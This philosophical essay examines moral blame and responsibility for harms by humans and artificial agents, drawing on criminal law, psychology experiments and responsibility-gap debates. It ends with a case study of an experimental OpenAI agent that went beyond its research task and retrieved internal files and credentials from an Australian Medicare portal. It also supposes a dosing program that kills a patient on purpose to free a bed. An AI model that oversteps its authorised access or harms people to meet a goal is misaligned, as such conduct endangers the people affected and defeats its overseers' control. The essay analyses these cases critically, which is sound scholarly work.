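Most of us would call the nurse who wanted the house a murderer. We would mainly blame the man for what the threatened nurse did, and the pharmacist for the mislabelled syringe. We might think the nurse who mixed up her syringes was careless, but we would not treat her as a murderer. The film is the same each time, so these differences in blame, like those between the three brokers, must depend on something it doesn't show.

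People can also deserve blame when they do no harm. If the nurse who wanted the house had picked up a syringe of salt water by mistake, the patient would have lived, but she would still have tried to murder him. People even blame one another for attitudes and character, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014) points out. A patient's son might resent a nurse who hoped his father would die, even if her care was impeccable.

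Floridi's thirty seconds of film are therefore too little evidence for judging blame. A defender of the functional view can reply that we should look at more of the nurse's behaviour, including what she would have done in other circumstances. Suppose a colleague had come in and read out what was really in the syringe. The nurse who had picked up the wrong syringe and the nurse whose syringe was mislabelled would both have stopped at once. The threatened nurse would have gone on unless she heard that her daughter was safe. The nurse who wanted the house would have waited for her colleague to leave.

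This reply is correct but incomplete. These tendencies matter because they are either part of the nurse's beliefs and intentions or evidence of them. Excuses therefore concern what led her to press the plunger, not only that she pressed it.

### Quality of will

On Strawson's account, resentment responds to ill will or indifference. Philosophers call accounts like this quality-of-will theories. The nurse with the mislabelled syringe was trying to relieve her patient's pain, so his family has no ill will to resent.

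The threatened nurse is a harder case. She knew the injection was fatal and gave it deliberately. If blame depended only on knowledge and intention, she would be as blameworthy as the nurse who wanted the house. Quality-of-will theorists can say that she cared about her patient and gave him the injection only because someone had forced her to choose between him and her daughter.

Nomy Arpaly develops this idea in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003). On her account, praise and blame depend on whether people respond to what makes an act right or wrong, even if they have mistaken beliefs about it. Her best-known example is Huckleberry Finn, who believes he ought to hand over his friend Jim, an escaped slave, but cannot bring himself to do it. Arpaly thinks Huck still deserves credit because he is responding to Jim as a fellow human being. Similarly, a nurse who killed a rich old man might sincerely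 believe it was no great wrong and still deserve blame, if his life meant nothing to her.

Michael McKenna compares holding someone responsible to a conversation in *Conversation and Responsibility* (2012). An act, like a remark, can have a meaning that depends on the will behind it. If the nurse kills her patient for his house, his family will take the act to mean that his life mattered less to her than the house. They respond with anger, and she can answer with an excuse, an apology or defiance. For McKenna, a responsible agent must therefore be able to understand what blame means and reply to it, which Arpaly's theory does not require.

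### The guilty mind in criminal law

To convict someone of a serious crime, prosecutors normally have to prove both a prohibited act and a guilty state of mind, which lawyers call *mens rea*. The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 to guide state legislatures, distinguishes four such states.

| State of mind | What it requires | A nurse who fits it |
|---|---|---|
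| Purpose | A conscious aim of bringing about the result | She gives the injection so that the patient will die and she will inherit his house |
| Knowledge | Awareness that the result is practically certain | She gives it to save her daughter, knowing that it will kill him |
| Recklessness | Consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk | She suspects that someone has mixed up the syringes, but doesn't bother to check |
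| Negligence | A grossly careless failure to notice such a risk | It never occurs to her to read the label |

If the threatened nurse is charged with killing the patient, she cannot say that she lacked a guilty state of mind, so she needs the separate defence of duress. Under the Model Penal Code, a threat of violence can excuse her if a person of reasonable firmness in her situation could not have resisted it. English courts do not accept duress as a defence to murder, a rule the House of Lords confirmed in 1987. Lawyers on both sides can agree about what was in her mind while disagreeing about how much we can demand of a frightened parent.

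Whether a defendant was aware of a risk can affect which crime they are convicted of. In 2022 Tennessee tried a nurse for reckless homicide after she injected a patient with a drug that causes paralysis instead of the sedative she had meant to give. On that charge, the jury found her guilty only of the lesser crime of criminally negligent homicide, which does not require awareness of the risk.

English judges briefly adopted a more outward test of intention. In 1960 the House of Lords restored the murder conviction of a man named Smith, who had driven off with a policeman clinging to his car. The judges held that the jury needed to decide only what an ordinary person would have foreseen, not what Smith himself had foreseen. Many lawyers objected, and in 1967 Parliament instructed juries to decide from all the evidence what the defendant had actually intended or foreseen. Juries still relied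 on outward evidence, but only to work out the defendant's state of mind.

### Blame without a guilty state

Negligence is a good reason to doubt that blame always depends on a mental state. If it never occurs to a nurse to read the label, her fault is that she didn't think to do it. Civil courts often apply tests that don't refer to anyone's state of mind. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists what an American claimant generally has to show to win a negligence case: a duty, a breach of it, a causal link, a legally sufficient connection with the injury, and damage. A court decides whether the nurse breached her duty by comparing what she did with what someone taking reasonable care would have done.

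Quality-of-will theorists can answer that people tend to notice what matters to them. If a nurse fails to read labels because her patients bore her, her carelessness expresses indifference. But some lapses don't express indifference. In *Who Knew?* (2009), George Sher describes a woman who leaves the family dog in a hot car while she goes into her children's school, gets caught up in a long dispute, and forgets the dog. People may blame her even if she loves the dog.

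In the 1960s, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart defended punishment for negligence. He asked whether someone had failed to take precautions that any reasonable person would have taken, and whether she could have taken them, given her own mental and physical abilities. A nurse who had just suffered a concussion, for example, might not have been able to. On Hart's account, a negligent person need not have had any guilty thought, but she must have failed to pay attention when she was able to.

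Negligence is therefore a problem for Johnson's version of the mental-state view, which requires every moral act to come from an intention to act. She could say that the nurse who did not read the label at least intended to give the injection. But a nurse who forgets to switch off a pump does not intend anything. A looser version of the view, which requires moral agents to have minds but does not require a separate intention for every wrong, fits both cases.

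Under strict liability, a defendant may have to pay even if nobody was careless, but the reasons for this often have little to do with blame. Nguyen and colleagues quote Justice Traynor of the Supreme Court of California, who argued in a 1944 case about an exploding Coca-Cola bottle that manufacturers can insure themselves against such injuries and spread the cost among the public. This is a good reason to make the bottling company compensate the waitress whom the bottle injured, but not to resent the company. Strict liability shows that institutions can allocate losses without judging anyone's mind, but it doesn't show that blame is independent of minds.

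### Replacing the nurse with a program

Suppose the hospital uses a program to read patients' records, work out their doses and control their drip pumps, and the program gives a patient the same fatal dose. We can ask which of the nurse's four stories could also be true of the program.

The nurse's slip and the mistake about the label have clear counterparts in the program. It might have calculated the right dose but sent the wrong number to the pump because of a software fault. Or it might have relied on the pharmacy's database, which gave the wrong strength for the drug. Engineers could use the program's records to tell these cases apart. They could even rerun the program with a correct database to see whether it gave a safe dose, which they couldn't do with the nurse. But diagnosing what went wrong would excuse the program only if it would otherwise have been a fitting target for blame.

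Duress applies less easily to a program. An intruder might threaten to switch off three other patients' pumps unless the program gives the fatal dose. If the program gives weight to every patient's life, it faces a dilemma much like the nurse's and might give in for similar reasons. If the intruder threatens to delete the program instead, whether this could excuse it depends on whether it has anything to lose and whether its survival matters enough to weigh against a patient's life. A program that the hospital could restore from a backup within minutes would have a very poor excuse.

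To illustrate purpose, suppose the hospital has told the program to maximise free beds. The program works out that the patient's death would free one, waits until no nurse is nearby and gives the dose. This differs from a software fault because the program chose the dose in order to kill him. If an intention is a state that guides planning and action in this way, the program intended to kill him.

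It is less clear that the program showed ill will or indifference. We accuse the nurse of indifference, but not a falling brick that hits someone, because the nurse was able to care about her patient. That charge would fit the program better if it normally took patients' interests into account, for example by avoiding painful doses and warning doctors about side effects, but set them aside whenever it needed a bed. If it had never been able to consider patients' interests, blaming the people who built it that way would be more accurate. On McKenna's theory, we would also have to ask whether the program could understand the family's complaint and answer it.

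Negligence raises a similar question. We could say the program fell below the standard of reasonable care if it did not check whether the dose was plausible, but Hart would also ask whether it could have checked. If it had a safety check and failed to use it, we can at least compare it to the nurse who did not read the label, whereas the failure was its designers' if they never gave it one.

The differences between slip, ignorance and purpose therefore still apply when a program replaces the nurse, if we understand beliefs and intentions by what they do. This conclusion fits Semler's view better than Johnson's. Whether the difference between good and ill will also applies depends on what it takes to care about someone. Véliz would say that the program cannot care unless it can feel.

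### How people decide whom to blame

In *A Theory of Blame*, Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014) defend the path model of blame, which describes how people assign blame in a series of steps. People first notice that something has gone wrong and ask whether an agent caused it. If so, they ask whether she acted intentionally. If they think she acted intentionally, they consider her reasons and blame her less if those reasons justified what she did. If they think she acted unintentionally, they ask whether she should have prevented the outcome and whether she could have.

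The model fits the four nurses well. People consider the reasons of the nurse who wanted the house and the nurse who acted under threat. They ask whether the nurse who picked up the wrong syringe should and could have been more careful. They will probably conclude that the nurse with the wrong label could not have prevented the death.

The mock-juror experiment by Nguyen and colleagues gives the model some support for unintentional harms. Participants divided the fault for an accident among several people and companies. When they thought that one party had more of the obligation and capacity to prevent the harm than another, they gave that party at least as much fault in 84 per cent of comparisons. Randomly reshuffling the shares would have given a figure of about 58 per cent. But the model did not predict the size of the shares well. Participants often gave quite different shares to parties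 they had each described identically.

People do not always work through the steps in order. Niemi and Young (2014), in *Blaming the Victim in the Case of Rape*, suggest that victim blaming may be an exception to models like this one. *Blaming Mindreaders* discusses a rival "blame-first" model, in which people hold someone responsible before they decide whether the act was intentional, and the first judgment can influence the second. The best-known evidence of such influence comes from an experiment Joshua Knobe published in 2003. He told people about a company chairman who approved a profitable plan and did not care how it would affect the environment. When the plan harmed the environment, 82 per cent said the chairman had harmed it intentionally, but when the plan helped, only 23 per cent said he had helped intentionally, although his attitude was the same.

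People might also be more willing to blame a being they think can plan or feel. *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007) investigated this using 2,399 completed online surveys. Respondents compared 13 characters, including a baby, a dog, a chimpanzee, adult humans, God and a robot called Kismet. Each survey asked about one mental capacity, such as feeling pain, or one personal judgment, such as which of two characters would deserve more punishment if both had caused someone's death.

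The capacities fell into two groups, which the researchers called "experience" and "agency". Experience included hunger, pain, pleasure, desire and consciousness, while agency included self-control, memory, planning and thought. Across the characters, deserved punishment had a correlation of 0.82 with agency and 0.22 with experience. Reluctance to harm a character had a correlation of 0.26 with agency and 0.85 with experience. People thus seemed to connect punishment much more with the ability to plan and control oneself than with the ability to feel.

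This result is awkward for the claim that ordinary blame depends mainly on consciousness, but it has limits. The correlations rest on only 13 characters. The researchers also counted "morality" as an agency capacity, so it is unsurprising that agency went with deserving punishment. Other psychologists later argued that people recognise three groups of capacities, related to the body, the heart and the mind, each of which mixes agency with experience. In *Mind Perception Is the Essence of Morality* (2012), Gray, Young and Waytz also gave suffering a larger part in moral judgment. They proposed that people understand wrongs by imagining an intentional agent who harms a victim, though even on this account only the victim has to suffer.

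*Edible agents with perceptible minds* reports that Kismet scored below adult humans for agency and even further below them for experience. People now see language models in a similar way. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* reports that people generally credit systems such as ChatGPT with moderate agency and hardly any experience. If the pattern from 2007 still holds, people should be fairly willing to blame such systems even though they think the systems feel almost nothing.

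### Experiments on blaming machines

In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) compared how people judge a human, a company and a robot for the same act. They analysed answers from 513 Americans, who each read a story about "Jarvis", who manages a farm's potato fields and uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis was an employee, a subcontracting firm or a robot with artificial intelligence that could make its own decisions. Jarvis knew about the pollution in some versions but not in others. The weather also varied, so that either many people became seriously ill or nobody did. Participants rated how wrong the act was and how much blame Jarvis deserved on scales from 1 to 7.

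Knowledge affected blame far more than any other factor. It explained about 22 per cent of the variation in blame that the other factors did not account for, compared with about 4 per cent for the type of agent. Participants ascribed knowledge and desire to the human, the company and the robot to much the same degree. They did not prefer weaker wording for the robot, such as that Jarvis "had information", when the researchers offered it. However, participants in the knowledge condition had already read that "Jarvis knows this". The experiment therefore shows that people accept a description of a robot as knowing something, but not that they would conclude this themselves from watching one.

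When people in the story fell ill, participants blamed the robot less than the human or the company. They also seemed to blame the robot less when its act did harm than when it did not, although bad outcomes usually increase blame. This difference needs confirmation, because it was only just statistically significant when the robot knew about the pollution and not significant when it did not know. Stuart and Kneer suggest that harm may prompt people to look for a human who is really responsible. Later papers have cited the experiment both as finding similar blame for all three agents and as finding less for the robot, and each summary is right about part of the results.

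Lima, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, asked participants to judge how aware a machine was. In their main study, 3,315 Americans read about a harmful act in medicine or war by an AI program, a robot or a human. On a four-point scale from 0 to 3, the average awareness rating was 0.54 for the machines and 1.92 for the humans. Yet the average rating for deserved punishment was 1.42 for the machines and 2.41 for the humans. Participants mostly doubted that punishing a machine would deter it or achieve retribution. They also opposed giving machines property or physical independence, which the researchers regard as necessary for legal punishment.

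These answers seem to separate punishment from mental states. Participants who expected deterrence or retribution were keener to punish a machine, but those who expected it to reform were not. This suggests that people weren't simply using "punishment" to mean repair, although they did think that machines could learn from what they had done. Some of the wish to punish may also be an impulse that people would not defend on reflection. *Till I can get my satisfaction* (Ungless, Horne and Ross, 2025) describes an experiment in which a computer divided money unfairly. Participants gave up some of their own reward to reduce the computer's, although they later recognised that money meant nothing to it.

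Autonomy also affects blame. *Who is responsible?* cites an experiment by Furlough and colleagues in which participants blamed a non-autonomous robot about as much as the surrounding conditions, but blamed an autonomous robot almost as much as they blamed a human. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) examines this in more detail through five online experiments with British and American participants. In the stories used, someone loses money because a human or an AI system hacks into bank accounts. The table shows average blame, on a scale from 0 to 100, for five versions of the story from two experiments with about 160 participants each.

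| What happens | Blame for the human | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The human tells the AI to hack the accounts, and it does | 87 | 47 |
| The human asks the AI to make money, and it decides to hack | 50 | 74 |
| The AI decides by itself to seek money and to hack | 49 | 73 |
| The AI tells the human to hack the accounts, and the human does | 87 | 57 |
| The AI asks the human to make money, and the human decides to hack | 94 | 25 |

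Participants mainly blamed whoever had chosen the hacking, but they also held humans to a higher standard than AIs. When an agent had only followed an order to hack, they rated the human's blame at 87 and the AI's at 47. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see a human as freer to refuse. Participants did not blame the AI any more when it had also chosen its own goal, which in the story was to gain power.

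Participants also thought the AI was better able to foresee the losses when it had chosen to hack the accounts than when it had followed orders, although it broke into them in both stories. A blame-first model would predict this, since blame could be influencing beliefs about the AI's mind. But participants may also have been making a reasonable inference, because an agent that plans a robbery has probably thought more about the consequences than one that follows instructions.

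Nguyen and colleagues instead asked participants to divide a fixed amount of fault. They recruited 199 Americans as mock jurors, and each judged two of four accidents involving generative AI. In the first round, participants divided the fault among the victim, the company that had deployed the AI, the person using it and the AI itself. In the second round, the researchers told them that the AI was not a legal person and could not bear fault, so they had to divide the fault among the other three.

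About 36 per cent of the participants assigned some fault to the AI in at least one story. The researchers had taught them to assess fault by asking whether a party had lacked care, had made a difference to the outcome and could have foreseen the harm. One participant wrote that "the developer and the AI both showed lack of care". The accidents were all unintentional, so participants could fault the AI without thinking it had meant any harm, but most of them never did.

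Three participants at first divided the fault for a leaked manuscript in the same way, giving the victim 10 per cent, the company 40, the user 35 and the AI 15. In the second round, one moved the AI's whole share to the company. Another increased the three remaining shares roughly in proportion. The third reduced the company's share to 30 and raised the victim's to 25 and the user's to 45. Overall, in 71 of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI, some of its share went to the victim or the user. In 26 of the 95 judgments that the researchers could compare with a proportional increase, the company received less than that increase would have given it.

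The results suggest that many participants thought of the AI as a separate cause of the harm. If they had blamed it only as another name for the company, most of its share of the blame should have gone back to the company. The results do not show that participants thought the AI had a mind. People who attributed more agency or experience to the AI systems they used every day were only slightly more likely to assign fault to the AI in the stories, with correlations of 0.12 and 0.11. Both are far below the correlation that Gray and colleagues found between agency and punishment, but the questions were about everyday systems rather than the ones in the stories, so the study may have missed a stronger link.

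In a final round, the researchers explained legal rules under which a small change in fault could greatly change what the victim received. Participants rarely changed their judgments enough to make that difference. A few who did also reinterpreted the facts. One reduced a victim's fault from 20 per cent to zero after deciding that the victim could not have foreseen what an editor would do. So wanting a certain outcome may occasionally affect what people say about someone's mind, but it did not do so often in this experiment.

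### From what people do to what they should do

These experiments show that, in practice, people distinguish between agents, both human and machine, according to what the agents knew, chose and could have prevented. An account of ordinary blame that left out these factors would be inaccurate. The experiments are also evidence against the claim that people refuse to blame anything they believe to be unconscious.

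Surveys of how people assign blame cannot show that people are right to blame a machine, as Stuart and Kneer say of their own results. Ungless and colleagues mention the trials of animals in medieval Europe. In 1386, for example, a court in Falaise, France, had a sow hanged for killing a child. A survey of the townspeople might have found strong support for the punishment, but that would not have shown the sow was guilty. Prejudice can also distort blame. According to *Who is responsible?*, people revise their judgments when they receive new evidence, but biases appear when they feel less need to justify themselves, such as when they judge members of another group.

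Sometimes we should not blame a person who deserves blame. Brink and Nelkin (2024) point out that blaming a guilty person can be counterproductive, or hypocritical if the critic has done the same thing. A doctor who regularly skips safety checks may have no standing to condemn a nurse who is at fault for failing to read a label. A participant who gives the nurse a low score for blame might therefore mean that she did little wrong, or only that condemning her would achieve nothing.

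The same doubt affects high scores for machines. Someone who gives the dosing program 74 out of 100 may believe that it disregarded the patient's life, or may only want the hospital to stop using it. To judge whether the family's anger at the program would be fitting, we would need to know whether it could have taken the patient's life into account and why it gave the dose.

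## Who answers when an artificial agent does harm

If the dosing program is not a fitting target for blame, the patient's family will look for someone behind it. They may find careful engineers, thorough tests and a hospital that followed every instruction. Nobody seems to have done wrong, but the death does not seem like a death in a storm, since a system selected the dose. Several philosophers expect artificial agents to make such cases common. If they are right, denying moral agency to machines could damage the practice of holding people responsible, even if the parity premise is false, because victims could hold nobody responsible for a growing share of the harm they suffer.

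### Control, knowledge and desert

When a chainsaw injures someone, we can usually trace responsibility to a person or company, such as a careless user or a manufacturer that sold it with a loose chain. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that we can't always do this with machines that learn. He relied on two conditions also listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy: people are responsible for an outcome only if they had some control over it and could have known what their acts might lead to. Someone who follows the manual can't know what a learning machine will do after a year of use, because its manufacturer doesn't know either. The programmer wrote its learning procedure but not the rules it has acquired since, and if it is a neural network, she can't simply read them off. Some machines learn by trial and error, so they have to make mistakes while in use.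 Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge.

A person can lack control or knowledge without lacking both. A doctor may be able to switch off the dosing program but have no reason to do so until the patient is dying. The designers of a trading program may know that it will occasionally ruin a client and still be unable to stop a particular sale, because it makes hundreds every second. Neither lack excuses people who are at fault for it. A drunk driver who can't brake in time has lost control of his car, but we blame him because he chose to drink. Philosophers call this tracing, since they trace the blame back to an earlier choice. A responsibility gap therefore requires that everyone involved lacked control or knowledge, and that nobody was at fault for lacking it.

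In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have clearly surrendered. The aircraft has not malfunctioned. It might, for example, have calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. Sparrow considers three candidates for blame. The programmers could not control what the aircraft would choose, and may have warned the army about this. The officer who sent it into battle did not pick the target, and Sparrow thinks it becomes less fair to blame the officer as the weapon becomes more autonomous. The aircraft itself cannot be punished, because nothing we do to it would make it suffer. Sparrow concludes that armies should not use such weapons, since fighting justly requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths.

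Sparrow's argument works only if the aircraft has enough autonomy to relieve the officer of blame but not enough to bear the blame itself. If "autonomous" means only that it flies without an operator, it is hard to see why the officer is not to blame. A man who rolls a boulder towards a village can't steer it either, but he is still to blame for the harm it does. If "autonomous" means that the aircraft freely chooses for its own reasons, the officer has a better excuse, but there is also a stronger case for calling the aircraft a moral agent. Sparrow compares it to a child soldier, who makes choices but is not fully responsible for them, so a being can fall between the two. But we blame commanders who send children into battle more severely than commanders who send adults, so the comparison doesn't help the officer.

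John Danaher identifies a different gap in *Robots, law and the retribution gap* (2016). When an agent does serious harm, people tend to want a culprit who deserves to suffer for it. Robots will cause more of the harm as they take over more tasks, but Danaher argues that they are not proper subjects of retribution and that their makers will often have done nothing bad enough to deserve it. The gap arises when people want retribution but nobody deserves it. He warns that people may then punish scapegoats or lose faith in the law, though he adds that opponents of retribution could see the gap as a chance to win people over.

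An insurance scheme could compensate the patient's family, but it would not meet their wish to see someone punished. That wish is not evidence that anyone deserves punishment. Strawson thought resentment is a response to ill will or indifference and fades when we learn there was none. Families come to accept that nobody was to blame for a death from a rare disease. Psychologists would have to study whether families could learn to think of the dosing program in the same way, but experiments in which people wanted to punish machines give some reason to doubt it.

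### A responsible machine that nobody can punish

Tollon concludes that a machine may one day be morally responsible for a harm when no human is, whether or not anyone could punish the machine.

Responsibility doesn't depend on punishment. If a murderer dies the night before his arrest, nobody can punish him, but he is still responsible for the murder. We can say what he deserved, his victim's family can resent him, and his regiment can take his name off its memorial. These responses make sense partly because he could have understood the charge against him. The example therefore doesn't show that an agent could be responsible if it had never been able to understand or answer any complaint.

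There could be two versions of the dosing program, neither of which anyone can punish. The first can explain to the family why it raised the dose, recognize that its reasons did not justify the risk, and check with a doctor next time. The second only sends numbers to a pump. Calling the first program responsible would at least give the family someone, or something close to someone, to question. If Tollon calls the second program responsible, the family learns only that it caused the death, which the engineers had already told them.

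Tollon could say that responsibility is a fact about an agent, whether or not it helps victims. This position is consistent, but it removes one of his reasons for holding machines responsible, which was that doing so would help with harms for which no human is responsible. It also doesn't narrow Danaher's gap, because people who want a culprit to suffer will not be satisfied by a machine that cannot suffer.

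A machine that could answer for its actions would fill part of the responsibility gap, but probably not all of it. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguish the lack of anyone to blame from several other problems, including officials being unable to explain decisions to the public. If a hospital's program could accurately explain its decisions, that might solve the problem of public explanation for the hospital. It would not give a patient's family anyone to blame unless the program could also have cared about the patient.

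### People who chose to use it

Many philosophers think that responsibility gaps are rare or don't exist, because people decide to build and use artificial agents. A hospital that lets a program set doses doesn't know which mistake the program will make, but it knows that such programs make mistakes. Likewise, the owner of a dog that bites can't predict which visitor it will bite, but we still blame him for leaving the gate open. Tigard argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that our practices are flexible enough to deal with harm by machines without leaving a gap.

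What people can foresee also changes with experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a programmer who, as an experiment, released a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. It spread much faster than he expected. Few people at the time had experience with worms, so it was debatable whether he had been negligent. Nobody would accept that excuse today. A responsibility gap that results from ignorance may therefore close after the first few accidents, although a new kind of system can open another.

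Tracing works less well when the decision to use a system was reasonable. Suppose the dosing program makes a tenth as many fatal errors as doctors and nurses, and the hospital has tested it, monitored it and told patients about the risk. It would be strange to blame the hospital for a decision that saves so many lives. If the program still kills a patient, perhaps nobody is to blame, just as there may be nobody to blame when a well-tested vaccine causes a rare fatal reaction. In *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller similarly argue that the crucial question about autonomous weapons is whether using them distributes risk fairly, rather than who is responsible for each death.

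The best answer to the claim that denying machine agency damages responsibility practices is that those practices have always included the verdict that nobody was at fault. People could not excuse anyone without it. A hospital that was not at fault would still have a duty to find out what happened, tell the family and compensate them. The engineers may also feel something stronger than a stranger's pity. Bernard Williams, in *Moral Luck* (1981), describes a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We would think less of him if he felt no worse than a bystander, even though we would also tell him not to blame himself.

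Other apparent gaps arise because too many people are at fault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the problem of many hands and illustrates it with the Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine that gave massive overdoses of radiation to six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. The software contained errors, the company tested it badly and exaggerated its reliability, and investigators followed up accident reports poorly. One operator had seen so many cryptic error messages that she ignored them. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who analysed the accidents, found it hard to blame any one person. If ten people each did something wrong, there is no gap in responsibility, though it is difficult to work out what each of them did. Something may still seem to be missing if each fault was small, because no one person deserves all the anger that three deaths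 arouse. Holding the company responsible as a group would satisfy some of that anger.

### Sharing responsibility and volunteering for it

In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018), Nyholm objects that Matthias and Sparrow treat machines as if they acted alone. Humans usually give a self-driving car or a military robot its goal, supervise it and can take it out of service. Nyholm concludes that we should look for responsibility among the humans in these roles. The machine may do most of the work, but that doesn't reduce the supervisor's responsibility. If an adult persuades a child to climb through a shop window and pass out the cameras, we still blame the adult, even though the child does nearly everything.

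Supervision can be mostly nominal, though. Someone who watches a reliable system for eight hours can't stay alert enough to catch its one mistake in half a second. Madeleine Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) argues that such operators often absorb the blame for a system they barely control, much as the front of a car absorbs a collision. In 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber with a crime, but they charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver's phone had been streaming a television programme, so she deserved some of the blame. Federal investigators also faulted Uber, partly for doing too little to stop drivers becoming inattentive. Nyholm is right to look to the supervisors, but his approach should also include the people who decided how much one supervisor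 could be expected to notice.

In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2015), Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens propose that a person of sufficiently high rank agree in advance to answer for whatever an autonomous weapon does, even if this agreement is that person's only connection to a particular killing. An army could then refuse to use any weapon that no senior officer was willing to vouch for, which would give officers a strong reason to ask about its tests.

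Agreeing to take responsibility for an artificial agent can create a duty to explain, apologise, pay or resign, but it is much less clear that it can make someone deserve blame. If a mother promises to pay for any window her son breaks, she owes the neighbour for the glass, but she isn't to blame for breaking it. If an officer signs such an agreement without reading the agent's test results, we can blame him for not reading them, but we could do so without the agreement. Voluntary responsibility therefore ensures that someone has to answer for the harm, but not that anyone deserves to be punished for it.

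Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 similarly requires a company to accept responsibility for how a self-driving car behaves before the authorities will approve the car. The person in the driving seat then can't be prosecuted for the way the car drives itself. This protects that person from ending up in the position of the safety driver in Tempe, and it lets victims pursue a company that can afford to pay.

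### Machines as scapegoats

Johnson, by contrast, fears that once people call computers agents, they will stop looking for the humans who built and deployed them. Air Canada tried a similar move after its chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his flight. When the airline refused to pay and Moffatt took the case to a tribunal in British Columbia, Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In 2024 the tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay him about 800 Canadian dollars.

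Air Canada would have deserved to lose its case even if its chatbot had been a moral agent. Airlines have to answer for what their human staff tell customers, even though those staff are moral agents. Holding one party responsible need not make another less responsible. If a gang leader orders a robbery, the robber's guilt does not reduce the leader's. So someone can accept that a machine is responsible and still hold its developers fully responsible.

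People may still treat responsibility as a fixed quantity. Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed the human much less when the AI had chosen to hack the bank accounts, although they could have given both high scores. Some of that difference was reasonable, since asking a system to make money is not as bad as telling it to steal. But a company accused of carelessness would have an obvious interest in saying that its product made the choice. That is a good reason to be careful about how companies describe their systems, but not a reason to think that machines could never be moral agents.

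### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent ran on an experimental model that OpenAI did not intend to release and that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI was giving the model research questions of the kind users might ask. In this case the question was about government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria, and OpenAI expected the model to answer it from published figures. The agent instead retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and also wrote files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen anyone's medical records.

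Almost two months passed before OpenAI recorded the Medicare breach. In July its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI began to review its earlier training and evaluation runs. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, according to the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. On 10 September OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff there found the message the next day, and the prime minister's office heard about it on 19 September. OpenAI said in the email that there was no evidence the model had accessed credentials, but its later account listed credentials among what the model had retrieved.

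After an OpenAI agent hacked a Medicare web portal, Australian ministers spoke of it as they might of a burglar. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said it "didn't accept 'no' for an answer", and that his deputy said it had scaled the fence. But Albanese directed his complaint at OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, rather than at the agent. The company replied that its models "took actions we did not intend", according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

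This reply has the form of one of Strawson's excuses, "He didn't mean to". It is a good answer to an accusation that OpenAI spied on Australia, but not to a charge of carelessness, since careless people don't intend the harm they do either. OpenAI also admitted in *How we will do better for Australia* (28 September 2026) that its models had accessed government websites without authorisation, and said it was sorry.

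Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, repeated the apology at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. Altman had declined to attend, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Kwon said that the company would in future notify those affected immediately and monitor its models more closely during training. It was also reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. Kwon explains in Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* that OpenAI delayed its warning because it wanted to understand more of the facts.

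There is no responsibility gap over the delay, because people at OpenAI knew about the breach in August and chose to wait. The breach itself is a better candidate for one, since nobody at the company seems to have known about it while it was happening. But OpenAI set the task, gave the agent internet access and decided which safeguards to leave out, so it had plenty of control over the conditions. Whether it should have foreseen the breach depends partly on what its agents had done before June. If the review finds earlier runs in which agents got around restrictions, OpenAI will find it harder to claim, as the programmer with the worm could, that this was new.

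The Australian government may also have been at fault. Albanese said that investigators would ask why the government's own systems had failed to detect the breach, and Kwon agreed at the hearing that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. If the government was at fault, it let the public down, but that would not make OpenAI any less to blame.

OpenAI was both the developer, which built the model, and the operator, which gave it a task and ran it. The table applies the main views of moral agency to each role.

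| View | The agent | OpenAI as developer | OpenAI as operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson | A moral entity that acts together with its makers and users, not a moral agent | Took part in the breach through the way it designed the model | Took part through the task it set and the safeguards it left out |
| Himma and Véliz | Not a moral agent unless it is conscious (Himma) or can feel pleasure and pain (Véliz) | To blame if it built the model carelessly | To blame if it supervised the agent carelessly |
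| Semler | Not a moral agent unless it understood moral reasons and could act on them | To blame if it built the model carelessly | To blame if it supervised the agent carelessly |
| Floridi and Sanders | A source of harm that engineers should correct or switch off, but not blame | To blame for its own intentions and carelessness | To blame for its own intentions and carelessness |
| Tollon | Possibly responsible, even if nobody can punish it | Not responsible if it could not have foreseen the breach | Not responsible if it could not have prevented the breach |
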